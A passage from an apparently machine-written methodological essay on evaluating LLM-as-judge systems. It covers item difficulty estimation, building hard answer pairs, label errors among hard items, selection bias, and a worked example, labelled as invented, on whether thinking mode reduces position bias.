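which peaks at about 81% accuracy for pairs and 68% for items with four options. So an evaluator who mainly wants to compare accuracy should aim for pairs that the judge gets right about 80% of the time, while one who wants to measure position bias should use nearly equal answers.

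*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of the Rasch model to the grades that 17 open models gave students' science answers, then sorted the answers into five groups by estimated difficulty. In the second-hardest group on one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B was almost never right, while OpenChat-3.5 was right 67% of the time. Part of any drop in accuracy on harder answers results from the method, because the same models' mistakes determined which answers counted as difficult.

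The study also suggests how much data these estimates need. Ability estimates from two halves of the answers had a correlation above 0.99, but difficulty estimates from two halves of the 17 models had a correlation of only 0.79. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 models, and its difficulty estimates from two halves had a correlation of 0.99. An evaluator with only a few judges should therefore group items into broad difficulty levels and not rely on the estimate for any single item.

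### Piloting the items

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a good pilot, although its purpose was to compare versions of commercial models. The researchers tried 30 items from each of 11 benchmarks on three models, ten times per item. They considered only benchmarks where at least 35% of the items had an accuracy between 10% and 90% for at least one model. They also left the pilot data out of the main analysis.

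The repeats matter because average accuracy can hide a lack of useful items. A judge that is right 80% of the time on every pair scores 80%, and each verdict gives 0.16 units of information. A judge that is always right on four-fifths of the pairs and always wrong on the rest also scores 80%, but its verdicts give no information.

To compare thinking with standard judging, an evaluator needs to pilot the test items in both modes. The thinking judge may be right 98% of the time on a pair that the standard judge gets right 70% of the time, so the test needs items with a range of difficulty.

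The pilot also has to use the same judge that is being evaluated. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions to remove any that a model could answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20% on the remaining items with the question hidden, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%.

### Making hard pairs with a right answer

JudgeBench builds difficult pairs from questions that a model answers inconsistently. Tan and colleagues took questions with checkable answers, such as competition maths problems, and sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o. They dropped questions where the answers were all right or all wrong, and for the rest they paired a right answer with a wrong one. A model that can't solve a problem reliably will probably also struggle to tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Using one model also keeps the style similar, so the judge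 can't rely on style to pick the winner. A second model helped remove answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting.

These pairs were hard enough to show the effect of reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. RewardBench's maths and coding pairs would have left much less room for such differences, since the best model already scored up to 97% on them.

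GPT-4o's mistakes have since become easy for the strongest judges, so an evaluator should generate new pairs with a current model. The model that generates the pairs affects how hard they are. The four decision models Subramanian tested on JudgeBench scored 74–78% on the additional pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 81–85% on the GPT-4o pairs.

**Single-error edits** give the evaluator more control. The evaluator copies a good answer and changes one step, so the location and type of the error are known. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in part of M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images. The edited answers have an error in the working but keep the correct final answer, so a judge can't choose by checking the result. Thinking raised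 the accuracy of GLM-4.5V, an open hybrid model, from 68% to 99% on incidental slips such as copying errors. On faulty logic, the standard mode already scored 97%, so thinking could add at most 3 points.

**Including both short and long right answers** lets evaluators tell whether a judge is finding the right answer or just preferring the longer one. M-JudgeBench has pairs in which the right answer is short and the wrong one long, and pairs with the reverse. The table gives judges' accuracy in percent with thinking off and on.

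| Pair | GPT-5 | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer short, wrong answer long | 42.2 → 47.4 | 46.2 → 34.2 |
| Right answer long, wrong answer short | 76.9 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 70.2 |
| Average | 59.5 → 59.7 | 55.1 → 52.2 |

Both judges favoured long answers. Thinking made this preference somewhat weaker in GPT-5 and about twice as strong in GLM-4.5V. Average accuracy barely changed for either model, so a wider quality gap can't explain the changes, and a test that reported only the average would have missed them. (The two GPT-5 versions may differ in more than thinking.)

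To make **equal-quality pairs**, evaluators can start with two correct solutions to the same problem by the same model. To test for length bias, they can pad one solution and compare the judge's verdicts before and after padding. If the judge consistently prefers one of the unpadded solutions regardless of order, the pair isn't equal for that judge, and evaluators should treat it as an ordinary pair.

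Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that items near the limit of the best models' ability require scarce experts and cost more to make as models improve. JudgeBench's method avoids some of this cost because a model supplies the subtle mistakes, but the method still needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Wrong labels among the hardest items

A judge also appears to fail when it is right and the label is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label. A strong judge gets 38 of the other 950 wrong and disagrees with the label on 40 of the 50. If an evaluator builds a hard test from these 78 apparent failures, more than half of its items will be mislabeled.

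Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often hard images are mislabelled in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were. Only 11% of the images that every classifier got wrong showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is what a benchmark builder would want from a hard item. The rates will be different for pairs of answers, but there too, selecting the items that models get wrong also selects for wrong labels.

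M-JudgeBench's hardest length test may include questions with wrong answer keys. The test uses questions that every sampled model had failed, and pairs the bare correct answer with a long incorrect solution. GPT-5 chose the correct answer 9% of the time without thinking and 21% with thinking. These low scores could reflect a strong preference for explanations or an inability to solve the problems, but questions that every model fails are also the most likely to have a wrong answer key.

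Item response theory can help find the bad labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied it to the answers 114 models gave on about 21,000 items, including those in RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Stronger models are usually more likely than weaker ones to agree with a correct label, so a label is suspect if they are less likely to agree with it. Of the 200 most suspect labels, 95% were wrong. For example, one answer about business etiquette was labeled better even though it included the false claim that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings.

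A much simpler method ranks items by how many of the ten best models rejected the label. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models and judged that 91.5% of the top 200 items had wrong labels. But if strong models share a mistake, both the ranking and this check could miss it, so people should make the final decision.

Label errors can also change which judge looks better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fast decision model called JEV scored 87.5% on 240 answers and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. After human reviewers replaced 28 of the labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. The reviewers also looked at 15 JudgeBench items that both judges had missed and found that 10 had no single defensible answer.

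Reviewers should see neither the original label nor the judges' verdicts. They should also check a random sample of the items the judges got right. If they check only apparent failures, corrections can raise a judge's score but never lower it.

### Items chosen because a model failed

Even with perfect labels, choosing items that a model got wrong exaggerates its weakness. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on every pair, and an evaluator keeps only the pairs the judge misses in one trial. The judge scored 0% on those pairs in that trial, but it will score about 80% on them the next time.

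Keeping only the pairs that a standard judge missed can also distort a comparison between thinking and standard judges. If the evaluator reuses the standard judge's original verdicts on those pairs, the thinking judge will look better even if the two are equally accurate. Running the standard judge again removes only part of this bias, because the selected pairs will still include more of the standard judge's persistent mistakes than of the thinking judge's.

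The effect can be very large. *ChartAttack* (2026) tested how much misleading charts lowered models' accuracy. Accuracy fell by 10 points on the full set of charts and by 71 points on those that had misled most of the models. JudgeBench has a milder version of the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs made from GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs made from its own. Some of that drop is because Claude's pairs are harder in general, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them than on its own pairs.

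How test items are selected can also change model rankings. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which the order of models depended on which model had filtered the test, and a model ranked lower when its own base model was the filter.

The best remedy is to use models outside the comparison to choose items. Another is to define difficulty by how the items are made. In RM-Bench, for example, a pair is easy if the better answer is more elaborate and hard if the worse answer is. But Land and Bikel found that some of its flawed answers were arguably better than the very brief correct ones, so those labels still need checking.

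Evaluators should also report results on items that nobody selected for difficulty. *M-GATE* (2026) did this for a test of grammatical errors. Models that were near chance on the selected items scored 0.68 to 0.94 on typical errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues rewrote trick questions until a strong model failed them. They state that the result exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

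### From pilot to report

Suppose a team uses a hybrid model to compare answers from maths tutoring systems. It wants to know whether thinking makes the judge more accurate and less biased by position. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The team pilots 30 pairs from each of three sources: ordinary pairs, single-error edits, and pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same model. The judge compares each pair five times in each order, both with thinking on and with it off. With thinking on, it scores 98% on ordinary pairs, 90% on edited pairs and 74% on same-model pairs. Detecting a bias of 0.5, the smallest that matters to the team, would take about 800 ordinary pairs, 175 edited pairs or 80 same-model pairs, if the pairs within each source are about equally hard.

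The team settles on 200 new pairs from each source, plus 200 pairs of equally good answers. People check the labels, and then both modes judge every pair in both orders. The table shows the order effect, which is how many percentage points more often an answer wins when it comes first, with a 95% interval.

| Pairs | Accuracy, off / on | Order effect, off | Order effect, on | Smallest detectable $b$, on |
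|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% / 98.0% | 7.5 (2.2 to 12.8) | Not measurable | 1.0 |
| Single error | 72.0% / 91.5% | 20.0 (11.4 to 28.6) | 7.0 (1.6 to 12.4) | 0.5 |
| Same model | 61.5% / 72.0% | 23.0 (13.7 to 32.3) | 19.0 (10.4 to 27.6) | 0.3 |
| Equal quality | – | 25.0 (15.5 to 34.5) | 23.5 (14.0 to 33.0) | 0.3 |

On ordinary pairs, the order effect with thinking on was 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The test could reliably detect only a bias of about 1.0 or more on these pairs, twice the size the team cares about, so the team reports "not measurable" and gives the raw figures in a note. Reporting only the 2.0 points would suggest, without enough evidence, that thinking had removed most of the bias.

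The equal-quality pairs give little sign that thinking reduces the order effect. Comparing the modes at equal accuracy suggests the same. At about 92% accuracy, the order effect was 7.5 points for the standard judge and 7.0 for the thinking judge. At 72%, it was 20.0 and 19.0. These comparisons use different pairs for each mode, so they are weaker evidence than the equal-quality pairs, which both modes judged.

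The team concludes that thinking improved accuracy by 6 to 20 points, depending on the pairs, and finds no evidence that it lowered position bias. The team can't rule out a moderate reduction, because the interval for the change on equal-quality pairs runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 12. It makes sense to turn thinking on and keep showing every pair in both orders.

Verdicts on the same pair are related, so a real study should resample whole pairs when it calculates the intervals. The usual formula for an accuracy interval also fails near 100%, because it gives a width of zero when every verdict is right. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 98.1% to 100% for 200 correct verdicts out of 200.

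### Why easy items still belong in the test

A random sample of ordinary items is the best guide to how often a judge will be wrong in use. If a developer collects 10,000 verdicts a week, the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy is 100 mistakes a week. Ordinary items can also expose the side effects of a fix. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained a judge to resist misleading features, and it did worse on the original pairs than on the altered ones.

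Repeating easy items can reveal failures that a single try usually misses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try. When a model had to be right on all four tries at all four variants, their average fell to 86%.

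This stricter score can separate models that look similar on a single try. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 on the stricter score, though refusals account for a few points of that gap. The stricter score also helps show whether mistakes are random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its mistakes had been spread randomly, it would have got all 16 tries right in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated on a few questions.

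Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the questions don't represent ordinary use. This selection affects the published scores less than usual, because 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. Even simple questions had labeling problems. An audit removed 115 of the 251 groups that had passed a check with human solvers, for reasons including ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

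An evaluator could test a judge in the same way by repeating each easy pair in both orders and with small wording changes, then counting the pairs the judge gets right every time. This might reveal a benefit of thinking that single verdicts understate. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its single-try accuracy from 91% to 96% and its stricter score from 63% to 81%. The stricter score rose from 55% to 98% on maths and symbol-manipulation questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.
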